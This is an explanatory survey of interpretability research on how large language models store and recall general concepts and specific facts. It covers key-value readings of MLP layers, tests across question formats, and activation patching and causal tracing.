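# How general and specific facts are represented inside large language models

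## What counts as a general or a specific fact in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that estimates the probability of each possible next token in a text, given all the tokens before it. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The standard notation for this probability, given in Loyola Marymount University's *Introduction to Large Language Models*, is $P(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters over a very large body of text so that the tokens that actually came next receive higher probabilities.

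A language model is not given a table of facts during training, yet a trained model that receives "The capital of France is" will put a high probability on "Paris", so it must contain the fact in some form. "The capital of France is Paris" is a specific fact, meaning a statement about one particular entity that nobody could work out from other knowledge. The model will also normally continue a sentence about the capital of an invented country as if that capital were a city. "Capitals are cities" belongs with general concepts, which are the categories, properties and relations that apply to many entities.

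Researchers usually write a specific fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital-of, Paris) in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026). This notation mixes general and specific knowledge. "Capital-of" is a general concept that applies to every country, and only the pairing of France with Paris is specific, so a model could handle the relation correctly and still have the wrong city for France.

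### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current large language models are transformers. Researchers mostly describe their internals in the terms that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out. The model first looks up the embedding of each token in the input. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, and each token in the vocabulary has its own. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

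Every layer has two parts. Attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, which many papers call the feed-forward layer) then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the last token's vector into one score for each entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities.

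*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) adapts an idealized example from earlier research to show how these parts might recall a fact, using the input "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head moves the information that the previous token was "Michael" into the stream of "Jordan". An MLP layer combines the two names into one direction that stands for the person, then adds other directions associated with him, including "plays basketball". Another attention head carries that information to the last token, where the model has to predict "basketball". The input doesn't mention basketball, so the association must come from the weights.

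Weights are numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every input. The network uses them to compute activations, the numbers specific to each input. Beckmann likens associations in the weights to standing beliefs, and features in the activations to beliefs that are active at the moment. The link between Jordan and basketball is in the weights even while the model processes a recipe, but it appears in the activations only when something triggers it. Saying that a fact "is in layer 20" can therefore mean either that the weights of layer 20 produce the fact or that the activations after layer 20 carry it, perhaps because layer 12 produced it.

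### The MLP layer as a key-value memory

Much of the research on facts concentrates on MLP layers, which account for about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters (its individual weights). Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading each of these layers as a memory made of keys and values. If one leaves out constant terms, the output for an input vector $x$ is

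$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i).$$

The key $k_i$ is a row of the layer's first weight matrix, the value $v_i$ is the matching row of its second, and the layer has $d_m$ such pairs. The layer takes the dot product of the input with each key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. A function $f$, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns each product into a coefficient $m_i$. The layer multiplies each value by its coefficient and adds up the results. If a key matched inputs about the capital of France, and its value raised the probability of "Paris", that pair would store the fact.

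Newer models use a gated MLP with a third matrix. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) writes out the same sum for it, changing only the coefficient to $m_i = (x \cdot g_i)\,\mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot k_i)$, where $g_i$ is a row of the gating matrix and Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. This coefficient can be negative, so a value vector can also lower the scores of tokens it would otherwise raise.

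The findings of Geva and colleagues are much stronger evidence that keys detect patterns than that each vector stores one fact. They studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, graduate students looked at the 25 text beginnings that produced the highest coefficients. The students found at least one recognizable pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes" and one in the last layer to text about television shows, and neither pattern is a fact.

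The values were harder to interpret than the keys. Geva and colleagues checked how often the token that a value ranked highest was also the next word in its key's strongest example. The rate was close to zero up to layer 10 and rose to 3.5% in higher layers, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the key-value pairs in a layer, and the layer's prediction usually came from the sum of their values. In at least about 68% of the examples, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single value vector in it.

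The formula cannot settle the matter because it is only a rewriting that holds for any network of this shape, including one with random weights. Beckmann makes the same point about matrix multiplication in general, noting that one can read the product as a set of patterns to detect or as a set of stored rows that the input scales, and that the two readings are mathematically equivalent. A good benchmark score can also mean little here. In Ye and colleagues' benchmarks, simple classifiers that predicted properties of a text from the coefficients reached an accuracy of 0.83 in the middle layer of Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.80 for a transformer with random weights.

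*The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats each value vector as a basic unit of storage. Its experiments switch off between 10% and 50% of the value vectors in a layer at a time, so they are weak evidence about what any single vector holds. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, is another reason to doubt that vectors and facts match one to one.

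A small controlled experiment shows that a transformer can store facts in its embeddings rather than its MLP. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers to memorize randomly assigned attributes of 4,096 invented subjects under as many as 16 relations. When training could adjust the embeddings, each subject's embedding became approximately a sum of its attributes, one per relation, and the MLP selected the attribute for the queried relation. To test this, they froze the trained network, drew entirely new pairings of subjects and attributes, and calculated new subject embeddings to fit them. Without further training, the old MLP answered a substantial share of queries about the new facts, which a lookup table of the old facts could not have done.

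They also ran a version in which the subjects' embeddings stayed at random values. The facts had to go into the other weights, and the model needed at least 512 dimensions to memorize 16 relations, where 128 had been enough before. So facts of the same kind were stored in different places depending on which weights training could change, yet the key-value formula fit both networks. For models trained on ordinary text, Ravfogel and colleagues have only correlational evidence for their account.

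### Four contrasts behind "general" and "specific"

People may mean any of four contrasts when they call one piece of knowledge general and another specific. Examples that differ on one contrast are often alike on another.

The most familiar distinction is between a category and an individual. Some categories are more general than others. *Word Ladders* (Bolognesi, Collacciani and colleagues, 2024) describes a mobile game in which players start from a word such as "apple" and put more general words above it (fruit, food, object) and more specific ones below it (Fuji, Granny Smith). A word's position in the ladder, divided by the ladder's length, gives its specificity score. An individual such as Paris sits below every category in its ladder. Bolognesi and colleagues also warn against confusing specificity with concreteness. "Banana" differs from "food" in specificity and from "belief" in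 concreteness, and the two properties predict different things about how people process words.

How specific a fact is doesn't determine how often the training text mentions it. "The capital of France is Paris" is specific and extremely common, while "The capital of Palau is Ngerulmud" has the same form and relation but is rare. To vary frequency while keeping to individuals, Hong and colleagues built a test set of 525 Wikipedia subjects, such as historical figures, events and places, in three equal groups by page views from 2010 to 2019. Page views are only a proxy for frequency in the training text, which for most models nobody outside the developer can count. But the design avoids the common mistake of changing the kind of knowledge and its frequency together. A researcher who compares "capitals are cities" with the capital of Palau changes both, and cannot tell which one affected the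 result.

Some knowledge follows from other knowledge. "Paris is in Europe" is about an individual, but anyone can derive it from the facts that Paris is in France and France is in Europe. Beckmann similarly distinguishes contingent associations, such as Michael Jordan's with basketball, from conceptual ones, such as a bachelor's with being unmarried, which is part of what it is to be a bachelor. Ravfogel and colleagues' random pairings are an extreme case, because they don't follow from anything. There are $N!$ ways to pair $N$ subjects with $N$ attributes, so a complete record of one random pairing takes $\log_2 N!$ bits, or about 43,000 bits for 4,096 subjects, and no rule can shorten it. Real facts are rarely so arbitrary. For example, many capitals are partly guessable because a capital is often its country's largest city.

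| Statement | About | In the training text | Follows from other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals are cities | a category | implied constantly, seldom written out | yes, from examples |
| The capital of France is Paris | an individual | very common | no |
| The capital of Palau is Ngerulmud | an individual | rare | no |
| Paris is in Europe | an individual | common | yes |
| Dung beetles are scarabs | a category | rare | no |

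Only the two statements about the capitals of particular countries meet the definition of a specific fact. Even when a statement follows from others, such as "Paris is in Europe", a model may have stored it as well rather than deriving it.

Whether many or few inputs use a neuron, a direction in activation space or a part of the weights is a property of the trained network and cannot be determined from a sentence alone. The key that responds to "substitutes" is narrow because few inputs use it, though it holds no specific fact. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, place "Paris is the capital of France" between two poles. It is a particular piece of information, like a passage that a model recites word for word, but it does not depend on one wording. Arithmetic answers follow from rules, yet Merullo and colleagues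 found that removing weight directions that few inputs use impaired both arithmetic and fact recall. So knowledge that can be derived from rules can still rely on narrow parts of a network.

### Three meanings of compression

"Compression" also has three meanings. A model compresses facts when it uses fewer bits of its weights to store each one. Activations compress an input when they discard information that does not help predict the output. Engineers compress a finished model by deleting weights (pruning) or storing each weight with less precision (quantization).

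These can conflict. Activations might drop the difference between "France's capital is" and "The capital of France is" without freeing space in the weights for another fact, and pruning can delete the weights that hold the facts.

### The order of work

To find out how a model represents "the capital of France is Paris", researchers should first establish that the model can state this fact, and in response to which forms of question, because a search for where a fact is stored will return a location even if the model doesn't contain the fact. They can then look for the layers whose activations or weights affect the answer. The location they find is only a hypothesis until someone tests it, for example by altering the weights there and checking whether this fact changes while others stay the same.

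Researchers study general concepts such as "city" by reading a model's activations, because these concepts appear there as directions across many different inputs. Once they have looked at both general and specific knowledge, they can separate the weights that many inputs share from those that few use, and measure how many facts the weights can hold in total. Comparing weaker models with stronger ones comes last, because a difference between two models can come from the method as easily as from the models, and researchers need to know how each method misleads before trusting the difference.

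## Testing whether the model knows the fact, and in which forms of question

A language model can answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. If researchers search the model for a fact using only a wording that works, the location they find may be specific to that wording. A single wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. Researchers therefore need to ask about each fact in several ways and record which wordings the model answers correctly.

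### Setting up the test

Elhelo and colleagues describe a procedure others can copy. They took subject-relation-object triplets from five relations, such as a country's capital and a company's headquarters city, and put each fact into six formats.

| Format | Example | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The capital city of France is | 0 |
| Fill in the blank | The capital city of France is ___. | 0 |
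| Open question | What is the capital city of France? | 0 |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four options | 0.25 |
| Negative multiple choice | Which of two cities is not the capital? | 0.5 |
| Verification | True or false: the capital city of France is Paris | 0.5 |

Elhelo and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases for each combination of relation and format. A model might favor the first option in a list or answer "true" to everything, so they moved the correct option through every position and paired each true statement with a false one. The choice of wrong answers also affects how hard a question is. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out in *The Future of Facts* that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". Elhelo and colleagues drew their wrong answers from the other answers in the same dataset.

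To compare formats, they corrected for chance. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer and $c$ is the score from guessing, the corrected score is

$$p' = \frac{p - c}{1 - c}.$$

A probability of 0.7 becomes 0.6 in multiple choice and 0.4 in verification, but stays at 0.7 for an open question.

### Whether a fact appears in all formats together

If a model kept one copy of each fact for all formats, it should be able to use a newly learned fact in every format it had already mastered. Elhelo and colleagues tested this prediction on OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B, two open models with public checkpoints (copies of the weights from different points in training). They followed 230 facts across 105 checkpoints of the 7B model.

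They defined the emergence of fact $f$ in format $t$, written $E(f,t)$, as the first checkpoint at which its corrected score, averaged over paraphrases, exceeded 0.6. A format itself emerges, at $E(\cdot,t)$, once the model retrieves at least 25% of the facts in it. If $E(f,\bar t)$ is the first checkpoint at which the fact emerges in any other format, a shared copy implies

$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar t),\; E(\cdot,t)\big).$$

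Suppose a model first completes "The capital city of France is" reliably with "Paris" at checkpoint 12 and masters multiple choice at checkpoint 20. It should then pick Paris in multiple choice by checkpoint 20. First doing so at checkpoint 18 would fit the prediction, while taking until checkpoint 31 would violate it. If the model had mastered multiple choice at checkpoint 8 instead, the deadline would have been checkpoint 12.

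Elhelo and colleagues left out pairs that could not test the prediction, such as a fact paired with the format in which it first emerged. They also didn't count a missed deadline if the model had meanwhile lost the fact in the other formats or lost its ability to handle the format. That left 1,031 fact-format pairs for the 7B model, and the fact missed its deadline in 47.9% of them. The rate for the 32B model was 50.3%. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, the 7B model's rate barely changed, while the 32B model's fell to 33.5%, though on fewer pairs.

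A fact can become answerable in two formats at the same time without a shared copy, so only a delay between formats is evidence about whether the copy is shared. But a delay could also occur with a shared copy if the fact is weakly learned and the model handles one format poorly, which is possible even when it answers a quarter of the facts in that format.

Elhelo and colleagues also ran an analysis of variance to test whether one number for how well the model knows each fact and another for how hard each format is could account for the scores. These two numbers were not enough, because the interaction between fact and format explained 23% of the variance in log-probabilities in the final 7B model. Differences between facts explained 35% and differences between formats 3%. The remaining 39% came from differences between paraphrases within the same format, which is reason enough not to rely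 on a single prompt.

The interaction between a fact's fame and the question format is weaker evidence against a shared copy than it seems, because it can appear even if both formats use the same copy. Probabilities can't rise above 1, so a famous fact may score close to 1 in both an easy and a hard format, while an obscure one does so only in the easy format.

Success in completion predicts success in other formats better than success in multiple choice does. Facts that had emerged in completion had also emerged in other formats by the deadline 62–94% of the time. For facts that had emerged in either kind of multiple choice, the rate was only 3–42%, excluding verification as the target format. Picking out an answer probably takes less knowledge than producing it, so a correct multiple-choice answer is poor evidence that the model can state the fact.

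Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained eight open models on invented facts. The models could verify the facts before they could state them. After further training on new answers to the same questions, the models stated the new answers but still confirmed the old ones. Anyone who tested them only with open questions would have concluded that the old facts were gone.

### A fact the model has learned but cannot retrieve

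When a model fails in one question format, it may never have learned the fact properly, or it may have learned the fact but not how to retrieve it from that kind of prompt. Ordinary training makes these two causes hard to tell apart, because the fact and its wording appear together in the training data.

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated these two kinds of learning, mostly using Pythia-410M, a small open model. They first trained one copy of the model on 1,000 invented capitals written only as statements, and another on the same capitals written in five forms, including questions and dialogue. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

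Both copies then completed "The capital of X is" correctly for more than 99% of the new facts tested. The researchers next tried a list entry, "- Capital of X:", a form that was not in either copy's training data. The statement-only copy answered 0.0% correctly and the five-form copy 97.7%. The statement-only copy still scored zero after training four times as long on the new facts.

In the first stage, the model had learned a way of answering that did not depend on true facts about capitals. When Jang and colleagues paired every country with another country's capital there, accuracy on the list entry still reached 63.9%, and a first stage about currencies brought it to 90.0%. The benefit didn't extend to every wording, and accuracy for "X's capital is" rose only from 3.9% to 16.5%.

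The researchers then examined the activations at the last token before the answer, which they call the context state. In the statement-only copy, they used activation patching to replace the context state of the failing list entry with the one from the working statement. This raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. The reverse replacement cut accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. A context state taken from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well, at 95.1%, so the context state did not help by carrying a particular country's capital.

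A researcher who compared only the two prompts would find a place in the network that controls whether the model gives the answer. They could easily mistake it for the place where the model stores the capital, when it is actually specific to the prompt.

Jang and colleagues worked with small models and mostly with invented facts, and a model with broader training may need less help. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3% of the list entries before any intervention. Still, their result shows that a model can fail on one wording of a question even when it has learned the fact thoroughly.

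### Whether each format uses its own weights

Jang and colleagues' experiment is consistent with the model storing a fact once and learning separately how to retrieve it. Elhelo and colleagues argue that storage itself is partly specific to the format. To test this, they searched the weights of OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models for the neurons and attention heads behind individual facts. Their evidence about training comes from different models.

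For each pair of fact and format they trained a mask, a set of on/off switches with one switch for every MLP neuron and attention head. The training minimized

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}}.$$

The first term favors components that are necessary, so that switching them off should push the correct answer down to chance. The second favors components that are sufficient. It is tested by replacing "France" in the prompt with placeholder letters, so that the prompt no longer identifies the country, and then restoring only the selected components' activations from the normal run, which should bring "Paris" back. The specificity term penalizes any effect on the same fact in other formats or on other facts in the same format, and the last term keeps the selection small.

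On the dataset that the paper presents as representative, which covers countries' official languages, switching off the selected components in OLMo-2-7B lowered accuracy on the target fact in the tested format by 29–89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Restoring the components' activations recovered 69–102% of the accuracy that the placeholders had removed. Gemma-2-27B showed the same pattern on two datasets, with drops of 10–93% on the target and at most 2% elsewhere.

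Such a search might find separate components even if the model kept a single copy of the fact. Suppose the fact is spread thinly over thousands of neurons that every format uses, and open questions depend slightly more on some of them than multiple-choice questions do. A search through hundreds of thousands of neurons could pick out the ones that matter most to open questions. Switching them off might make the model answer open questions incorrectly, while the remaining neurons were enough for it to answer multiple-choice questions correctly.

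Elhelo and colleagues offer three replies. First, they measured the effects on paraphrases and other facts that they had kept out of the mask training, so the masks had not merely adapted to particular prompts. Second, they repeated the search without their original rule that the masks for one fact could not share components, and the masks still barely overlapped. On average, two masks shared 5% of the neurons that were in either, compared with 0.4% for random selections from the same layers. Third, they argue that if each format had its own machinery for reading a common store, damage to the machinery would hurt every fact in that format, and damage to the store would hurt the fact in every format, but they saw neither effect.

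These replies deal well with the simplest version of a shared store, but less well with the thinly spread one. The specificity penalty steers the search away from shared components whether or not the masks are allowed to overlap, and the remaining overlap was about twelve times the random level. The paper lacks a more convincing control, which would be to run the same search on a network built to keep one copy of each fact. Elhelo and colleagues warn that the selected components may not contain the whole fact. They also used only facts that the models answered well in every format, so less familiar facts may behave differently.

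Under either interpretation, components that are critical when the model answers an open question may hardly matter when it judges whether a statement is true. A claim about where a fact is located therefore needs to name the question format used and show results from other formats.

### What reasoning before the answer recovers

Elhelo and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B on facts about which country a landmark is in, having it either answer directly or write out its reasoning first. When they switched off the components for the tested format, the model lost 20–72% of its accuracy when answering directly and 12–30% when reasoning first. Switching off another format's components reduced accuracy more when the model reasoned first than when it answered directly. They infer that reasoning draws on the components for several formats.

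Reasoning can also bring out facts that a model otherwise almost never states. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, using two sets of 1,000 mostly single-step factual questions. It measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, for up to 100 samples. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on one set at some values of $k$.

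A high pass@100 doesn't mean that a user would get the right answer. More varied guessing could also raise pass@100, especially when the question asks for a year. Gekhman and colleagues limited the effect of guessing in one of the sets by choosing relations with many possible answers. Accuracy on a single attempt also improved.

Part of the gain came from extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original reasoning. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence once helped less. Repeating it beyond a certain length gave no further improvement, and accuracy never reached the level achieved with real reasoning.

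The content of the reasoning accounted for most of the rest. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model recalled while reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining list with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k. For example, the model failed to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but answered correctly when given a list of the earlier kings.

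The same process can lead the model to a wrong answer. On one set of questions, 71.1% of answers were correct when every recalled fact was true, but only 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more false recalled facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

Davidson and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models barely changed how often the models could state facts such as basketball scores and stock index prices. This is consistent with the gain from turning reasoning on, since the researchers compared different amounts of reasoning.

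Researchers should therefore test each fact with reasoning off as well as on. If a model can name a king only after listing his predecessors, its answer depends partly on the list it has just written, and searching its activations on the question alone may reveal little.

### Alberta or Canada

A model can also answer correctly at a more general level than the researcher intended. "Lake Louise Ski Resort is located in" has two correct continuations, "Alberta" and "Canada". A model that answers "Canada" may still know the province.

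Huang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Can Language Models Be Specific?*, built a test from pairs like this one. Their definition uses chains of facts: the resort is in Alberta and Alberta is in Canada, so the resort is in Canada, and Alberta is the more specific answer. Each test item has a subject $x$, a specific answer $s$ and a general answer $g$, and the score for a relation is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of items with } P(s \mid x) > P(g \mid x)}{\text{number of items}}.$$

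Here $P(s \mid x)$ and $P(g \mid x)$ are the probabilities the model gives to the two answers when the prompt names the subject. A score of 0.5 means no overall preference. GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa models averaged 0.57 to 0.63 over five relations, but only 0.42 to 0.50 for locations. These results are dated, but the test works on any model whose output probabilities are available.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the specific fact. When Huang and colleagues hid the subject, leaving only the statement that something was located somewhere, the models ranked the specific place above the larger one in only 4–23% of the pairs. They therefore favored the larger place even without information about the subject. Word frequency probably contributes to this bias, because the more specific place name was also the rarer word in about 95% of the location pairs.

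Comparing just two words can also mislead. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction Alignment*, placed the possible answers in a tree of concepts and added up the probabilities from the bottom. In an invented example, a model might give 0.30 to "Canada", 0.25 to "Alberta" and 0.15 to "Ontario". The word "Canada" is more probable than "Alberta", but the two provinces together have a probability of 0.40, and adding the 0.30 for "Canada" gives 0.70 for the resort being somewhere in Canada.

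Boggust and colleagues also compared the most probable word at or below the specific answer in the tree with the most probable word above it. For locations, BERT-large's preference for specific answers rose from 0.42 to 0.97, while GPT-2's fell from 0.48 to 0.45. This comparison has its own bias toward specific answers, because a place usually has many more places inside it than above it, and a wrong town in Alberta counts as a specific answer. When the researchers compared correct answers at any level with wrong answers of the same kind, BERT-large preferred a correct one for only 27% of locations.

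Researchers therefore need to score answers for specificity as well as correctness. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) ranks a correct answer above declining to answer, and declining above a wrong answer. If two answers are both correct, the more specific one ranks higher. For a resort in Alberta, "Alberta" would rank above "Canada", and "Canada" above "Ontario". If a model answers "Canada", a researcher can test whether it also knows the province by asking which province the resort is in, again using several paraphrases and formats.

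## Finding the layers that recall a fact

Once researchers have a wording that reliably makes a model answer "Paris", they can look for the layers that produce the answer. Most use activation patching, which Jang and colleagues used to compare two wordings of one question. To locate a fact, researchers instead compare a prompt with a damaged version of it.

### Activation patching step by step

For a prompt such as "The capital of France is", the method needs three kinds of run:

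1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher damages the information about the subject, for example by adding random noise to the embedding of "France". The model then usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but puts back one saved activation, such as the residual stream of "France" after layer 15. The later layers compute their activations from there.

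If $P$ is the probability of "Paris" in each run, the restored activation recovers this share of the lost probability:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.60 in the restored run. The corruption removed 0.70 and the restoration brought back 0.50, which is 71% of the loss.

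The researcher repeats the restored run for every token and layer, which takes 240 runs for a five-token prompt in a 48-layer model. The results form a map of where restoration helps most. A high share means that the activation carries enough information to bring the answer back. It doesn't show which layer supplied that information, because the residual stream is a running sum of the layers' outputs. For the same reason, adding up the shares of successive layers can count the same information more than once.

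To narrow the search, researchers restore only the output of an MLP layer or an attention layer. They often restore several neighboring MLP layers together, so "layer 16" on a published map can refer to a group of five layers. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring layers together produces sharper peaks than restoring them one at a time and adding up the effects (*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, 2023).

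They also recommend measuring the difference between two scores before the softmax, such as the score of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", instead of the probability of "Paris". Probability can hide components that make the correct answer less likely. If corruption has already reduced the probability of "Paris" to 0.02, restoring such a component can lower it by at most 0.02.

### How the choice of corruption changes the map

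| Method | What the researcher does | What it can distort |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Adds random numbers to the subject's embeddings | The network may enter states that no real text produces |
| Swapped subject | Replaces "France" with "Italy" | Hides whatever the two subjects have in common |
| Zero ablation | Sets a component's output to zero in a normal run | Zero may be far from any output the component normally gives |
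| Mean ablation | Sets a component's output to its average over many inputs | Keeps whatever the component contributes to every input |

The two ablation methods need no corrupted prompt. The researcher removes a component's contribution and checks whether the answer disappears.

According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), noise only slightly weaker than usual can leave the model able to give the correct answer, leaving little to restore. Noise can also disturb more than the subject. Zhang and Nanda tested it on sentences in which GPT-2 small has to work out which of two people receives an object. Earlier research had shown that one attention head in the first layer helps with this task, but under noise the head appeared to harm the answer and largely lost its normal attention pattern. Zhang and Nanda therefore prefer swapping in an ordinary prompt, such as "The Colosseum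 is in", to adding noise, which produces embeddings that correspond to no word.

Swapping one name for another can miss general knowledge that applies to both. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives an example that replaces Angela Merkel with Joe Biden. Patching with this swap finds components whose activations differ between the two names. It misses a component that represents "political leader", because that component's activation is the same for both and restoring it changes nothing. Similarly, swapping France for Italy can't locate the knowledge that France is a country. Finding that knowledge would require a replacement from another category, such as a company.

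### How the standard account arose

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) made an early claim that particular neurons express particular facts. It estimated how much each neuron contributed to the correct answer in fill-in-the-blank prompts. Suppressing the neurons with large contributions weakened the model's expression of the fact, and amplifying them strengthened it. The experiments used only fill-in-the-blank prompts, and later results from Elhelo and colleagues give reason to doubt that the same neurons would matter in other question formats. A neuron can also change the probability that a model answers "Paris" without storing any information about France.

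Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied whole layers using the noise version of activation patching, which they called causal tracing. They traced 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single residual stream vector, at the subject's last token after layer 15, brought back 8.7 points, about 47% of the loss. At that token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

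Meng and colleagues then restored vectors at the subject while holding the subsequent MLP outputs for that token at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of it. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead produced no such difference between lower and higher layers. The MLP layers in between therefore seemed to turn the name into something the rest of the network could use. They proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network recognize the subject and add what the model has memorized about it, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the last token. They conjectured that any of these middle MLP layers could store a given fact.

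The peak in the middle layers depends partly on corrupting the subject with noise. Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but swapping in a different subject produced one that hardly stood out. The noise peak was two to five times as high, depending on how many layers they restored together. They don't call the noise result an illusion, and in some arithmetic tasks swaps gave the sharper peak. Still, the height of a peak is poor evidence that facts occupy a narrow band of layers.

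In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how information gets from the subject to the answer. They tested the same GPT-2 model and the larger GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it answered correctly. They blocked attention from the last token to other parts of the prompt, a few neighboring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the words that express the relation cut it by 35–45%, with the effect at earlier layers. So the last token receives information about the relation before information about the subject.

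To find out what the subject's vector contained, the researchers applied the model's final matrix to it, as if the model were about to predict the next word, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. In the upper layers, almost half of these tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. When they used the average of the subject's token embeddings instead, the share was only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. Early MLP layers contributed most of the increase. This measure counts loose associations as well as facts. GPT-2's tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

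In about 70% of predictions, attention heads in the upper layers then extracted the attribute from the subject's vector. Later researchers usually describe recall in three stages, much as in the Michael Jordan example: early attention layers gather the name, early MLP layers enrich it with attributes, and the last token extracts the one the relation specifies. Geva and colleagues' three steps begin with enrichment and include a separate step in which the relation reaches the last token.

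Also in 2023, researchers tried to read the enrichment stage neuron by neuron. They used a narrow task, naming the sports of 1,500 athletes, and traced the lookup in Pythia-2.8B to five early MLP layers. They could not narrow it down to particular neurons or even to one layer. The sport became steadily easier to read from one layer to the next, which rules out the hypothesis of a clean division where the first of these layers give each name an arbitrary code and the later ones look it up. The researchers thought there might be little structure to find, since knowing one athlete's sport doesn't help with another's.

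*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) offers a different account of how the answer emerges. On a small set of facts, it found several mechanisms that each raise the correct answer's score, none of them enough alone. Suppose one component adds 3 to the scores of "Paris" and "French" because the prompt mentions France, and another adds 3 to "Paris" and "Rome" because the prompt asks for a capital. "Paris" then has a score of 6 and the other two have 3 each. If these are the only candidates, the softmax gives "Paris" a probability of

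$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + e^3 + e^3} \approx 0.91.$$

Without the component for capitals, the scores are 3, 3 and 0, and "Paris" falls to 0.49. Removing the component for France has the same effect. A researcher could find that either component is important, but neither contains the fact that Paris is the capital of France. In this example, the specific answer comes from combining a general preference for capitals with broad associations with France.

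Much of this evidence comes from GPT-2 and similar models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLP layers are important in GPT-type models, but found that factual associations in Qwen-based models are more concentrated in attention than in the MLP layers.

### Several layers and more than one route

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, examined the enrichment stage in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model, they took 2,000 prompts from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset. They kept only prompts with a one-token answer that the model got right.

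They first measured when the model has finished processing the subject, using an operation called *lock*. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they take the activations at the name after a given layer and copy them into every later layer at the same position, so later layers can't add anything to them. If the model still answers "German", those activations already contain what the rest of the network needs from the name. The earliest layer at which this worked was 4.61 on average in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, though some facts took until layer 15 or 20.

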